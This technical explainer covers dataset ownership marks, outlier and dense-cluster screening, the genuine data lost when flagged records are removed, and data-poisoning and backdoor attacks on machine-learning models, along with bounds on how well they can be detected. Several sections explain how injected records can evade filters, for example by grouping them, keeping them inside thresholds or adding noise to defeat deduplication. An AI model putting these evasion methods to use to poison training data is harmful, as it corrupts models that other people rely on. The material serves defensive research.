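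RaMark puts the mark in the relationship between columns. The owner chooses two secret directions, each combining several columns, and generates data so that the average position along one direction rises and falls in a wave as the position along the other increases. To check a suspect table, the owner looks for a wave of the right frequency. A generative model that accurately copies the relationships between columns should copy the wave too. In tests on two datasets, the mark survived regeneration much better than seven other marks.

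Nobody seems to have tested LDSS against regeneration. Its injected records make up about a tenth of the marked table and sit in ten compact regions, so an accurate generative model might reproduce them, but a less accurate one might smooth them out.

### Proof without injected records

Unlike LDSS, TableMark and RaMark require the owner to read the marks from a suspect table, so they don't help when the thief keeps the table private and offers only a model trained on it.

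*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests a model through queries without injecting anything, so a thief has nothing to remove. The method applies to tabular foundation models, which learn from a large collection of tables and can then make predictions about a new table from labelled examples supplied with the query.

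The owner sends the model many altered versions of the table and records its responses as a list of up to 678 measurements. One alteration gives the model some of the queried rows as examples with the wrong labels. A model that has never seen the table will probably repeat those labels, while one trained on it may still answer correctly.

The owner then does the same with other tables that the model can't have trained on, and fits an Isolation Forest to the results. If the forest flags the owner's table as an outlier, the model probably trained on it. Here the owner runs the outlier check, and each point is a whole table instead of a record. Individual measurements were weak evidence, but combining them gave an AUC of up to 0.99, depending on the model. The method needs a model that accepts labelled examples with each query, so it wouldn't work on the ordinary classifiers that LDSS was designed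 to catch.

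## How much genuine data is lost when flagged records are removed?

A screener who deletes every record that an outlier check flags will usually delete genuine records too. With a fixed contamination setting, the number is easy to calculate. Suppose a table has G genuine rows and I injected ones. At contamination c, the check flags c(G + I) rows. If its recall is r, then rI of the flagged rows are injected and the rest are genuine:

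genuine rows lost = c(G + I) − rI

Removing a fixed quota of flagged rows discards genuine data even when the table is clean, however well the detector ranks the rows. Adaptive methods such as TraceGuard are meant to reduce this loss.

### Two counts for LDSS

Wu and colleagues, whose LDSS mark sits in gaps inside a table, argue that a thief who deletes outliers will also lose many genuine rows. In their own results, an Isolation Forest with contamination set to 0.1 flagged at most about 60% of the injected rows. At that rate, in a table with 1,000 genuine rows and 100 injected ones, it would flag 110 rows, 60 of them injected. Deleting the flagged rows would remove 50 genuine rows and leave 40 injected ones.

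The forest is then twelve times as likely to flag an injected row (60%) as a genuine one (5%). This is the thief's best case, since 60% is the highest flag rate that Wu and colleagues report without dilution. If the forest flagged 20% of the injected rows, the thief would lose 90 genuine rows and remove only 20 injected ones.

The count changes if the thief dilutes the data, for example by mixing in nine more parts of genuine data, for a total of 10,000 genuine rows and 100 injected ones. The table below uses the highest flag rates reported for tenfold dilution. The figures for the two larger contamination settings apply to four of the five datasets.

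| Contamination | Recall | Rows flagged | Genuine rows lost | Injected rows left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 101 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 505 | 430 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 85% | 1,010 | 925 | 15 |

At the lowest setting, the thief removes half of the injected rows and loses about 0.5% of the genuine ones. The loss then rises steeply. Raising the setting from 0.01 to 0.05 removes about 15 more genuine rows for each extra injected row, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 removes about 50.

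The claim that removing flagged records must also remove many genuine rows therefore holds at contamination 0.1 but not at 0.01. The 50 injected rows left at 0.01 might still carry the mark, but the injection ratio would be about 0.5%, half the lowest ratio in the dilution tests.

The thief may lose fewer than 925 genuine rows, because the thief knows which rows came from the stolen table and has no reason to delete any from the other sources. If the forest flags genuine rows from every source at the same rate, only about 93 of the 925 come from the stolen table. The owner's main protection is still that a thief may not have so much similar data.

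### Marked photographs

Removing marks from photographs can mean losing far more genuine data. In *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs*, Wenger, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a mark that people can add to their pictures before posting them online. The user blends a faint second image into some of the pictures. A model trained on them learns to associate the blended image with the label those pictures share, such as the user's name. Adding the same image to other pictures then slightly raises the probability the model gives to that label, and the user can test for this rise by querying the model.

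Wenger and colleagues tested whether a trainer could use a nearest-neighbour outlier filter to remove marked pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs. They measured distances in the internal representation of a model trained on other images. Only one of the 100 classes contained marks, which should have made the marked pictures easier to spot, but the filter found them only at high false positive rates. The trainer would have to inspect the flagged pictures by hand or throw out a large share of the unmarked ones.

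The filter did well on very faint marks, but the owner's test often failed to detect marks that faint. (The paper also reports that stronger marks were easier to flag, so the effect of visibility isn't clear.)

Two backdoor detectors did worse than random deletion in a test where 25 classes had marks on 10% of their images, or about 1,250 of the 50,000 training images. Activation clustering, which flags the smaller of two k-means groups in each class, flagged 32% of the marked images and 36% of the unmarked ones. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about 400 marked images and 17,500 unmarked ones, while deleting the same number at random would remove slightly more marked images. Only 0.4% of the images flagged by spectral signatures had marks, compared with 2.5% of the whole dataset.

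### Does losing rows lower accuracy?

Wu and colleagues didn't measure how much accuracy a thief would lose by removing flagged records, but tests on other data suggest that the loss is often small. For instance, Paudice and colleagues' outlier detectors barely raised the error rate on clean handwritten digits.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for label checks. Three detectors searched 870,514 apps for wrong labels, and all three agreed on 7,598, under 1% of the data. Deleting suspected apps never raised the model's AUC above its starting value of about 0.79, and lowered it by at most 0.0055.

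According to the paper, this happened because the flagged records were difficult cases, which help the model learn where one class ends and the other begins. The test labels were also unreliable, so some real improvements may have counted as errors. A screener who trains a model on cleaned data but tests it on uncleaned data has the same problem.

In *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on cleaned and uncleaned versions of five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. One of their outlier checks was an Isolation Forest with contamination set at 0.01. Cleaning outliers lowered accuracy in nearly half of the cases. However, they replaced outlying values with a typical value for the column instead of deleting the rows, and did the same to the test data, so deletion could have a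 different effect.

Deleting outliers from a table marked with LDSS might even make a thief's model more accurate. The mark usually lowers accuracy slightly, so removing part of it could offset some of the accuracy lost with the genuine rows.

### Why a single rare record can matter

The number of rows lost is a poor guide to the damage, because some rows are much harder to replace than others. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much individual training images contribute to accuracy. They trained thousands of neural networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. If the networks labelled the image correctly only when it was in their training data, they must have memorised its label, because they couldn't learn it from the other images.

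On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, where 1 is the maximum. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when the same number were removed at random.

Removing a much smaller set had almost as large an effect on CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang identified training images that the networks had memorised and that clearly helped the networks label at least one test image. There were at most 1,015 of these, about 2% of the training data. Removing them lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images they had helped the networks label, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%.

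That is close to a worst case, because choosing the images relied on knowing which ones helped with the test. Some of the loss may also be an artefact. The strongest links, fewer than a fifth of the total, were almost always between near-copies or photographs from the same series, which are less likely to occur in real use.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why nobody can keep the useful rare examples and drop only the useless ones. The paper treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. In long-tailed data, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset will contain just one example of many of them. Some of these subpopulations will appear again when people use the model and others are too rare to matter much, but a single example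 doesn't show which kind it came from.

Feldman's theorem gives the cost of getting these single examples wrong:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

- n is the number of training examples.
- α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over all the subpopulations.
- α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training data. This makes τ₁ the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

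Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the kth most common is 1/k as frequent as the most common. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A model that had to guess their labels from ten equally common classes would get nine in ten wrong. Its error rate would be about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) above the lowest possible rate of about 15%.

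The theorem is about examples that a model fails to learn, but deleting an example has the same effect if the rest of the data doesn't reveal its label. If an outlier check with contamination set to 0.01 deleted 500 of the 50,000 examples, and each was the only example of its subpopulation, the error rate would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Deleting 500 examples at random would raise it by only about 0.07 points, because the data would still contain examples similar to most of them.

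Injected records benefit from the same uncertainty. There is no way to tell during training whether a rare feature will be useful later, and memorising it often helps the model. Wenger and colleagues rely on this for their marks.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that suppressed memorisation in an image model trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes had deliberately few images. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while its results on larger classes sometimes improved. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine rare features in new ways.

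But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets. None of these experiments used an outlier check to choose which images to remove, so the loss from a real check could be smaller.

### Small groups

Rare records often belong to small groups of people. *FairOD* (2020) explains that outlier detectors are designed to find statistical minorities, and that social minorities are often statistical minorities. In its example, the smaller group's outlier scores rose as the groups became more unequal in size.

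A small overall loss can therefore be a large loss for one group. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 genuine borrowers in the LDSS count are self-employed, and 30 of the 50 rows lost are theirs. The table loses 5% of its genuine borrowers overall but half of those who are self-employed.

Which group loses the most genuine records depends on the detector. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, then deleted up to 80% of one group. Isolation Forest flagged people in the smaller group more often and made more false alarms about them, because their records were further apart and random cuts isolated them sooner. LOF, which compares each record with its neighbours, instead made more false alarms about the larger group.

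LOF did badly when the disadvantaged group consisted of many small clusters. As the group broke up further, LOF flagged more of its members, until everyone it flagged belonged to that group. Ding and colleagues show that this can happen when each cluster has fewer than k members, because each member's k nearest neighbours then include people outside the cluster. A screener who raises k to catch planted groups of a given size will also flag some genuine groups of that size.

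Results on real data are less consistent. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examined two detectors on two collections of face photographs, with 222 groups in total. The detectors treated over 70% of the groups fairly and fewer than 2% unfairly every time. For the rest, the result depended on the detector and the photographs. Guha and colleagues also found that the outlier checks did not consistently flag some groups' records more often than others'.

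The effect on the resulting models was more one-sided. One measure compares how well a model recognises deserving people in each of two groups, for example borrowers who would repay. Cleaning up outliers widened the gap between groups in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. A different measure, applied to groups defined by two traits at once, such as white men and Black women, improved slightly more often than it worsened.

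Overall accuracy can hide these differences. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared two automated methods for choosing how to clean a table. They had the same accuracy, but one did better on rare classes. When both were optimized for the F1 score averaged over the classes, it scored 0.029 higher, before any tuning of decision thresholds. A screener should therefore compare results for each class and group before and after removal.

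### Deleting crowded records

The loss formula also applies to a dense-cluster check that flags a fixed share of records. The rows LDSS injects are no more crowded than genuine ones, so the check should do no better than chance. If a thief deleted the 110 most crowded rows from a table of 1,000 genuine rows and 100 injected ones, at least about 100 of the deleted rows would be genuine.

The genuine records lost to dense-cluster detection would mostly be duplicates and common cases. Wu and colleagues mention that one patient may have almost identical records at several hospitals, and Feldman and Zhang note that CIFAR-100 contains many near-copies. Losing such a record usually does less harm than losing a rare one, because similar records remain.

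A dense-cluster check can delete a whole cluster of genuine records. Suppose a loan dataset contains twelve genuine borrowers who each earn $50,000 and owe nothing. Ordinary deduplication would keep one of these records, but a dense-cluster check may remove all twelve, leaving the model with no example of a common type of applicant. Deduplication also loses information, because if nine of the twelve repaid and three defaulted, a single remaining row can't show that.

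Deleting common cases also changes the balance of the data. Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,000 genuine borrowers repaid, and the 110 rows in the most crowded parts of the data all belong to repayers. Deleting those rows raises the share of defaulters from 10% to 11.2%, so a model trained on the remaining rows will slightly overestimate the risk of default.

### Reviewing or down-weighting instead

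A screener can have people check the flagged records and delete only those that look injected. In the undiluted LDSS count, reviewers would have to check 110 rows and could in principle save all 50 genuine ones. In the diluted table, they would have to check 101 rows at contamination 0.01 and 1,010 at 0.1.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that remove undesirable text before a language model is trained. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of what these filters flagged. The filters' decisions were closely tied to lists of banned words. These four filters and three others applied to models' outputs flagged too many sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans.

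Reviewers can more easily judge whether a sentence is acceptable than whether somebody planted it. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed most of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. An LDSS row contains only values found in the genuine table, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong with it.

Outside records would help, since an injected borrower has no real loan file. But Guha and colleagues point out that checking against bank or medical records is slow and expensive, and impossible when the dataset doesn't identify the people in it. Unlike a thief, an honest trainer may be able to ask the data's source for such a check.

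The screener can also keep every flagged record but give it less weight in training. If each flagged row counts for a fifth of an ordinary one, the 50 flagged genuine rows in the undiluted LDSS count would count as 10, and the 60 flagged injected rows as 12. The dataset would lose the equivalent of 40 genuine rows and 48 injected rows, each four-fifths of what deletion would remove, so the ratio of genuine to injected data lost is the same as with deletion.

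Down-weighting flagged records instead of removing them keeps rare cases in the dataset. A model can still learn from a low-weight record if no other record contradicts it. But the same applies to rows that LDSS injects into a gap, where few genuine rows contradict them, so the mark may survive.

Some training methods protect small groups by giving more weight to records the model gets wrong. *Contextures* (2025) explains that one of these, CVaR, puts all the weight on the records with the largest errors, which makes it very sensitive to outliers. Keeping suspicious records and then training with such a method could give the injected ones more influence than ordinary training would.

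## What must a hostile injector give up to evade the checks?

An injector who wants to damage a model usually has to do less damage to stay hidden. A record changes a simple model most when it lies far from the genuine data, where an outlier check will find it.

In the lender's table, Row A raised the defaulters' average income by about $31,000. If a check deletes any defaulter whose income is more than $20,000 from the genuine average, a single injected row that evades it can raise the average of the five defaulters by at most $4,000.

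If m injected records join n genuine ones and all lie within r of the genuine average, they can move that average by at most rm/(n + m). At an injection ratio of 3%, that is about 0.03r. To move it further, the injector needs a larger share of the data or a filter that allows a larger r.

### A penalty for standing out

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They started with a published attack on LASSO, a method that fits a linear model and drops the columns that contribute little. The attack placed each injected record wherever it would raise the model's error most, within broad limits on the record's values.

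For each of three datasets (emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress), they made two such records and mixed them with 40 genuine ones. They scored all 42 with four detectors: an Isolation Forest, LOF, the distance to the nearest neighbour, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary data. All the detectors except LOF ranked the injected records as the most anomalous on every dataset.

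The next version of the attack limited how far each injected record could be from its nearest genuine neighbour. The injected records then rarely had the highest outlier scores, and most scored well below the most unusual genuine records.

One experiment measured how much damage an attacker gives up to evade a nearest-neighbour filter, using artificial data with 50 genuine records and one injected record. Without the filter, the injected record lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With it, the most damaging record that got through lowered accuracy only to about 94%, so the attacker kept roughly a quarter of the damage. A record just beyond the filter's threshold did no damage because the filter removed it. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold therefore has to leave a margin, which reduces the damage a little further.

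The strictness of the filter hardly affected accuracy, which was 93.9% at the loosest of three thresholds and 94.1% at the strictest. Frederickson and colleagues point out that a strict filter will start to reject new genuine records if the genuine data gradually changes.

The size of the trade-off on real data is less clear. On the three real datasets, outlier scores rose as the attack gained more freedom, but the results don't show how much the model's error rose with them.

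### Why grouping works against some filters

Koh and colleagues showed that an attacker can keep much more of the damage on some datasets. They tested their attacks against five filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

| Filter | What it flags | Does grouping help the injector? |
|---|---|---|
| Class average | Records far from the average of their class | No |
| Slab | Records far from their class average, measured only along the line between the two class averages | No |
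| Loss | Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Usually |
| SVD | Records that don't fit the main directions in which the data varies | Usually |
| Neighbour distance | Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Yes |

Koh and colleagues tested attackers who added 3% poisoned data without knowing which filter the trainer would use, so they judged each attack by its result against the filter that worked best. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the filters. Their own attacks raised the model's error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% when classifying IMDB reviews as positive or negative.

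Grouped samples evade the neighbour-distance filter by masking one another, as the twelve planted rows did at k = 10. Grouping also defeats the loss filter, because fitting sixty similar records lowers a model's total training loss more than fitting one stray record, so the model learns to fit the group. The SVD filter fails when enough records lie in an unusual direction, since they can make it one of the main directions.

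Grouping injected records does little against filters based on class averages, because a small group can't move an average very far. By the formula above, 3% of records at the edge of the permitted distance shift the average by only about 3% of that distance. Records further out could shift it more, but the filter would delete them. The attacker therefore has to look for the most damaging place within the permitted distance.

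The neighbour-distance and SVD filters added almost nothing to the defence. Koh and colleagues report that one of their attacks would have been just as effective if it had not had to evade these two filters. The class-average filter was essential, and the slab filter reduced the error rate by a few percentage points.

### The two-point theorem

Grouping injected records doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do to two common models, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, when each separates two classes with a straight boundary. Koh and colleagues proved that if a set of injected records can push such a model to a particular boundary, the same number or fewer can do so from only two locations, one for each class.

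In an SVM, each injected record that affects the boundary pulls on it in proportion to the record's coordinates. Thirty scattered records with the same label therefore pull exactly as hard as thirty copies of their average. That average also passes the filter if the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the region, as it does in a solid ball but not always in a ring.

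The theorem makes some assumptions that hold only approximately in practice:

- The permitted region stays fixed. In reality, the screener fits the filter to data that includes the injected records, so moving them changes the region. Koh and colleagues expect this to help the attacker, because grouped records tend to make their own location look normal.
- The attacker can use fractions of a record. The exact solution might call for 40.6 copies at one location and 59.4 at the other.
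- The model has only two classes. Koh and colleagues found that an SVM with c classes needs c(c − 1) locations, which is 90 for ten classes. If an attacker added 1,800 records to the 60,000 MNIST digits, each location would hold only about 20.

The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, whose training can end in different places depending on the random starting point.

### Would a dense-cluster check have caught them?

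All five of the filters Koh and colleagues tested flag records that are too unusual in some way. They didn't test a dense-cluster check, which would flag records that are too close together.

The grouped attacks look vulnerable to a dense-cluster check. The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so 3% is about 124 injected records, or 62 at each of the two locations if the attacker divides them evenly. At k = 10, the distances from each injected record to its nearest neighbours would be close to zero. The same kind of crowding made Beta Poisoning easy to detect. However, the check could also flag genuine spam, which often goes out in nearly identical batches.

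Koh and colleagues discuss an easier defence, deleting repeated records, but say that an attacker can add a little random noise so that no two records are identical while the group stays concentrated. This would defeat exact deduplication but not a dense-cluster check, which doesn't need the distances between records to be zero.

Adding more noise would make the injected records less densely clustered, but with thousands of columns it could also turn them back into outliers. Koh and colleagues had this problem with text data, where each column holds a word count, which must be a whole number. Rounding the values pushed the injected records apart and made outlier filters more likely to catch them.

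One of their comparisons suggests that an attack does less damage if it doesn't group its records. An earlier version of one attack, which adjusted every record separately, never raised the Enron error rate above 10%, while the improved version raised it above 20%. The improved version also differed in two other ways, so grouping explains only part of the gap. Nobody appears to have measured how much damage this attack could still do if it had to pass both an outlier check and a dense-cluster check.

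These attackers also knew the genuine training data, the test data and the trainer's method. When the trainer used a different training procedure or measure of error than the attackers expected, the loss filter removed much of the damage, but the other filters did no better. Koh and colleagues also assumed that nobody would read the data, and some of the poisoned emails might not have made sense to a person.

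### Datasets that leave the attacker little room

Some datasets are much harder to poison. On MNIST-1-7, which contains only handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and colleagues' attack barely changed the error rate.

Their failure alone wouldn't prove that the dataset is safe, since somebody else might find a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, dealt with this by calculating an upper limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter. They treated poisoning as a game. The attacker chooses records from the permitted region to make the total training loss (a measure of how badly the model fits its data) as high as possible, and the trainer chooses the model that makes it as low as possible:

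M = max over permitted injected records of [ min over models of (loss on genuine records + loss on injected records) / n ]

Here n is the number of genuine records. Loss is never negative, so the loss on the genuine records can't exceed the total. M is therefore a limit on how badly the poisoned model can do on genuine data.

The result assumes that the dataset is large enough for the model to do about as well on new data as on its genuine training data, and that the genuine records the filter removes don't matter much to the model. The second assumption could fail on data with many rare but useful records.

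Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to an SVM protected by the class-average and slab filters. The model's error rate on clean MNIST-1-7 data was about 1%.

| Class averages used by the filters | Injection ratio | Result on MNIST-1-7 |
|---|---|---|
| True averages | Up to 30% | Error of at most 4% in any attack tried, and a certified limit of 7% |
| Averages of the poisoned data | Up to 5% | Certified to be safe |
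| Averages of the poisoned data | 30% | Error of 40% |

A real screener can't know the true averages, so the last two rows are the realistic ones. At 30%, there were enough injected records to move the class averages, which turned the line between them. The slab filter turned with that line and let through records well outside the original permitted region.

Besides needing a lot of data, that attack placed almost all of the injected records at a single location. With 13,007 genuine images, an injection ratio of 30% means about 3,900 injected ones, and a dense-cluster check would very likely detect a group that size.

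IMDB was far easier to attack than the digits. With 3% of the records poisoned, the error rate rose from 12% to 23%, even though the filters used the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to IMDB having 89,527 columns, many of them irrelevant to the task, compared with 784 for the digits.

Irrelevant columns help an attacker because they force a distance filter to use a larger threshold. Suppose a table has 100 columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, and only one of them matters to the model. Genuine records typically lie about √100 = 10 from the average, so the filter has to allow at least that distance. An injected record can then be 10 standard deviations from the average in the column that matters and exactly average in the other 99. If the table had only four columns, the record could move just 2 standard deviations.

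A check on individual columns would catch this record. The slab filter also helps, but less on data like IMDB, where the two class averages are close together.

The certified limits apply only to models such as SVMs, whose training has a single best solution. Calculating them also requires clean data, so they are more useful for testing a filter in advance than for judging a suspicious dataset.

Instead of weakening the attack, an attacker can aim to change fewer of the model's answers. The attacks above were all meant to raise the error rate across the whole test set, which requires a large change to the model. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which about 50 poisoned records were enough to cause an error on one chosen test case. The LDSS ownership mark likewise changes a model's answers only in a few small regions.

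### A limit on judging records one at a time

Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. They argue that even a screener with a perfect model of the genuine data often can't stop an attacker from distorting the dataset's overall statistics with records that each look plausible.

There is a mathematical limit on any test that judges each record separately. Let P be the distribution of genuine records, meaning how often each possible record occurs, and let Q be the distribution of injected ones. A test flags some set S of possible records. Its recall is Q(S), the share of injected records that fall in S, and its false positive rate is likewise P(S). Therefore:

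recall − false positive rate = Q(S) − P(S)

This difference is largest when S contains exactly those records that are more common among injected records than among genuine ones. The largest value is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all possible records x, of |Q(x) − P(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since no choice of S can do better, every such test obeys this rule:

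recall ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q)

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use the same inequality in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to study how well anyone can tell AI-written text from human writing. The inequality holds for any kind of record.

If the distance is 0.2 and the screener accepts a false positive rate of 5%, recall can be at most 25%. With 1,000 genuine records and 100 injected ones, the screener would flag 50 genuine records and catch at most 25 injected ones.

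A test can reach this limit if the difference between the distributions is concentrated in a rare type of record. Suppose 5% of genuine borrowers and 25% of injected ones want a boat loan, and the two groups are otherwise identical. Flagging every boat loan gives a recall of 25% and a false positive rate of 5%. To stay this well hidden, the injector has to make the other 75% of the injected rows look just like genuine ones.

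Most cases are worse for the screener. If 40% of genuine borrowers and 60% of injected ones want boat loans, the distance is still 0.2. But to keep the false positive rate at 5%, the screener can flag only one boat loan in eight, and recall falls to 7.5%.

### Why groups give more away

Tests that look at several records together can detect injections that tests of single records miss. Suppose an injector picks one genuine-looking record at random and plants twelve copies of it. Each copy, taken alone, follows the genuine distribution, so the total variation distance is 0 and no test of single records can beat guessing. A dense-cluster check can find all twelve because it compares the records with one another.

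A screener can also test a batch of records from the same source. In the first boat-loan example, an honest account that submitted 100 loan records would include about 5 boat loans, while an injector's account would include about 25. If the screener flags accounts with more than 12, it will wrongly flag less than 1% of honest accounts and miss less than 1% of injectors' accounts. A test of single records could catch at most a quarter of the injected ones at a 5% false positive rate.

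Chakraborty and colleagues show that whenever the injected and genuine distributions differ, detection becomes possible with enough records. The number needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, so an injector who halves this distance forces the screener to collect about four times as many records. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cautions that such results assume both distributions are known and the records are independent. A screener rarely knows the injected distribution, and may not know which records came from the same source.

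A similar limit applies when the screener only wants to know whether a dataset contains any injected records. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a dataset that is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and prove that even the best test is wrong at least this often:

error ≥ ½ − ½ × (expected number of injected records) × TV(P, Q)

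If an injector adds 20 records and the distance is 0.01, the error is at least 40%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If the injector adds 100 records and the distance is 0.2, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees no protection. An injector who wants this guarantee must add very few records or make them very similar to genuine ones. The formula also assumes that the injector draws each record independently, so it doesn't cover planted copies.

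A screener can miss injected records even when the total variation distance between genuine and injected records is large. Suppose genuine records are spread evenly over a trillion possible values, and an injector uses only a secret 1% of those values. The distance is 0.99, and anyone who knew the secret list could remove nearly all the injected records with few false alarms. But every injected record has an ordinary value, so a screener without the list has almost no way to identify them unless the dataset is large enough for values to repeat.

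Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible records is unlimited, then for every detector there is some combination of genuine data and backdoor on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector is given the exact genuine distribution and the backdoored records follow an almost completely different one. For finite data, they calculate that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest tables. Detectors can still work against particular attacks, but only with some assumption about the attacker.

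### When a backdoor is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument with photographs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A model trained on these pictures learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to answer "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but possible, so a screener has no obvious reason to call it an attack.

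Some backdoors exist without any injection. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every image with such an influential feature would also flag genuine photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence depends on some assumption about the data or the attack. Many defences assume that poisoned and clean records separate in a model's internal representation, and an attacker who knows this can design records that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Another assumes that common features are enough for good accuracy, but Feldman's work on rare examples suggests that they often aren't.

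One defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength here is how much the model's output on records with that feature changes when the training data includes one more such record. This makes evasion difficult, because a backdoor has to be strong to work. If some genuine feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature without injecting anything.

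To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, then removed the 10% of images that scored highest. In a test with 1.5% of the images poisoned, the original model correctly classified only 20% of images containing the trigger. After the removal, the retrained model correctly classified 85% of them, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 percentage points. Activation clustering made no difference in the same test.

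The assumption can fail when too many samples are poisoned. In one test with 5% of the images poisoned, even half of the dataset contained so many triggers that adding another made no difference, and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the dataset solved the problem, but a screener wouldn't know in advance which sample size to use.

Records with barely visible changes can also be detected through their effect on the model. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled images so that a model misclassifies one chosen picture. They examined each image's gradient, which describes how that image would change the model during training. In one attack on CIFAR-10, only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success, and the gradients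 of those images became isolated from the rest early in training.

Yang and colleagues used an outlier check in a different feature space, repeatedly dropping images with isolated gradients during training. This cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from about 95% to 90%.

Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to make the effective images form groups in gradient space to evade the defence. They expect this to require much more computation and perhaps weaken the attack, but they didn't test this expectation. Starting from similar-looking images wouldn't be enough, because their gradients can still move apart during training.

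## What other evidence helps when the checks find nothing?

A screener who finds no outliers or dense clusters can still use information that neither check considers, such as labels, verified examples and the source of each record. Adding a column to the comparison never reduces the total variation distance between clean and injected records, and may increase it. That distance limits how well any test of single records can tell the two apart, so in theory extra information can't make detection worse. In practice, each kind of evidence has its own drawbacks, including false alarms.

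### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

A label-aware neighbour test flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies this test to images that an attacker has altered slightly without changing their labels. A poisoned picture of a frog still looks like a frog to a person, but a trained model represents it much like the aeroplane that the attacker wants misclassified. Its nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation are therefore aeroplanes, so the test can flag it even though its "frog" label is correct.

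Setting k to more than twice the number of injected records keeps them in the minority, as with Jiang and Zhou's rule for distances. With k at 5,000, the number of images per class, the test caught 799 of 800 poisoned images over 16 trials and discarded 0.6% of the clean ones. Discarding the 1% of images farthest from their class averages caught only 395 of the poisoned images.

Han and colleagues got much worse results from the same test. With 500 poisoned images in the dataset, it caught between 19 and 219 on average, depending on the attack, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were genuine. Peri and colleagues had warned that the test depends on poisoned images lying among images of another class. Too few may have done so in the later experiments.

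Genuine records also fail the test where classes overlap. Suppose a borrower with an income of $52,000 and a debt of $18,000 defaults after losing a job. The three nearest genuine rows in the lender's table all belong to repayers, so the test flags this borrower too. A larger k doesn't help, because if 30% of the borrowers in some region default, most borrowers in a large neighbourhood there will be repayers, and the test will flag every defaulter. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, the share of apps that a neighbour test flagged stayed close to 27% at every k from 5 to 50.

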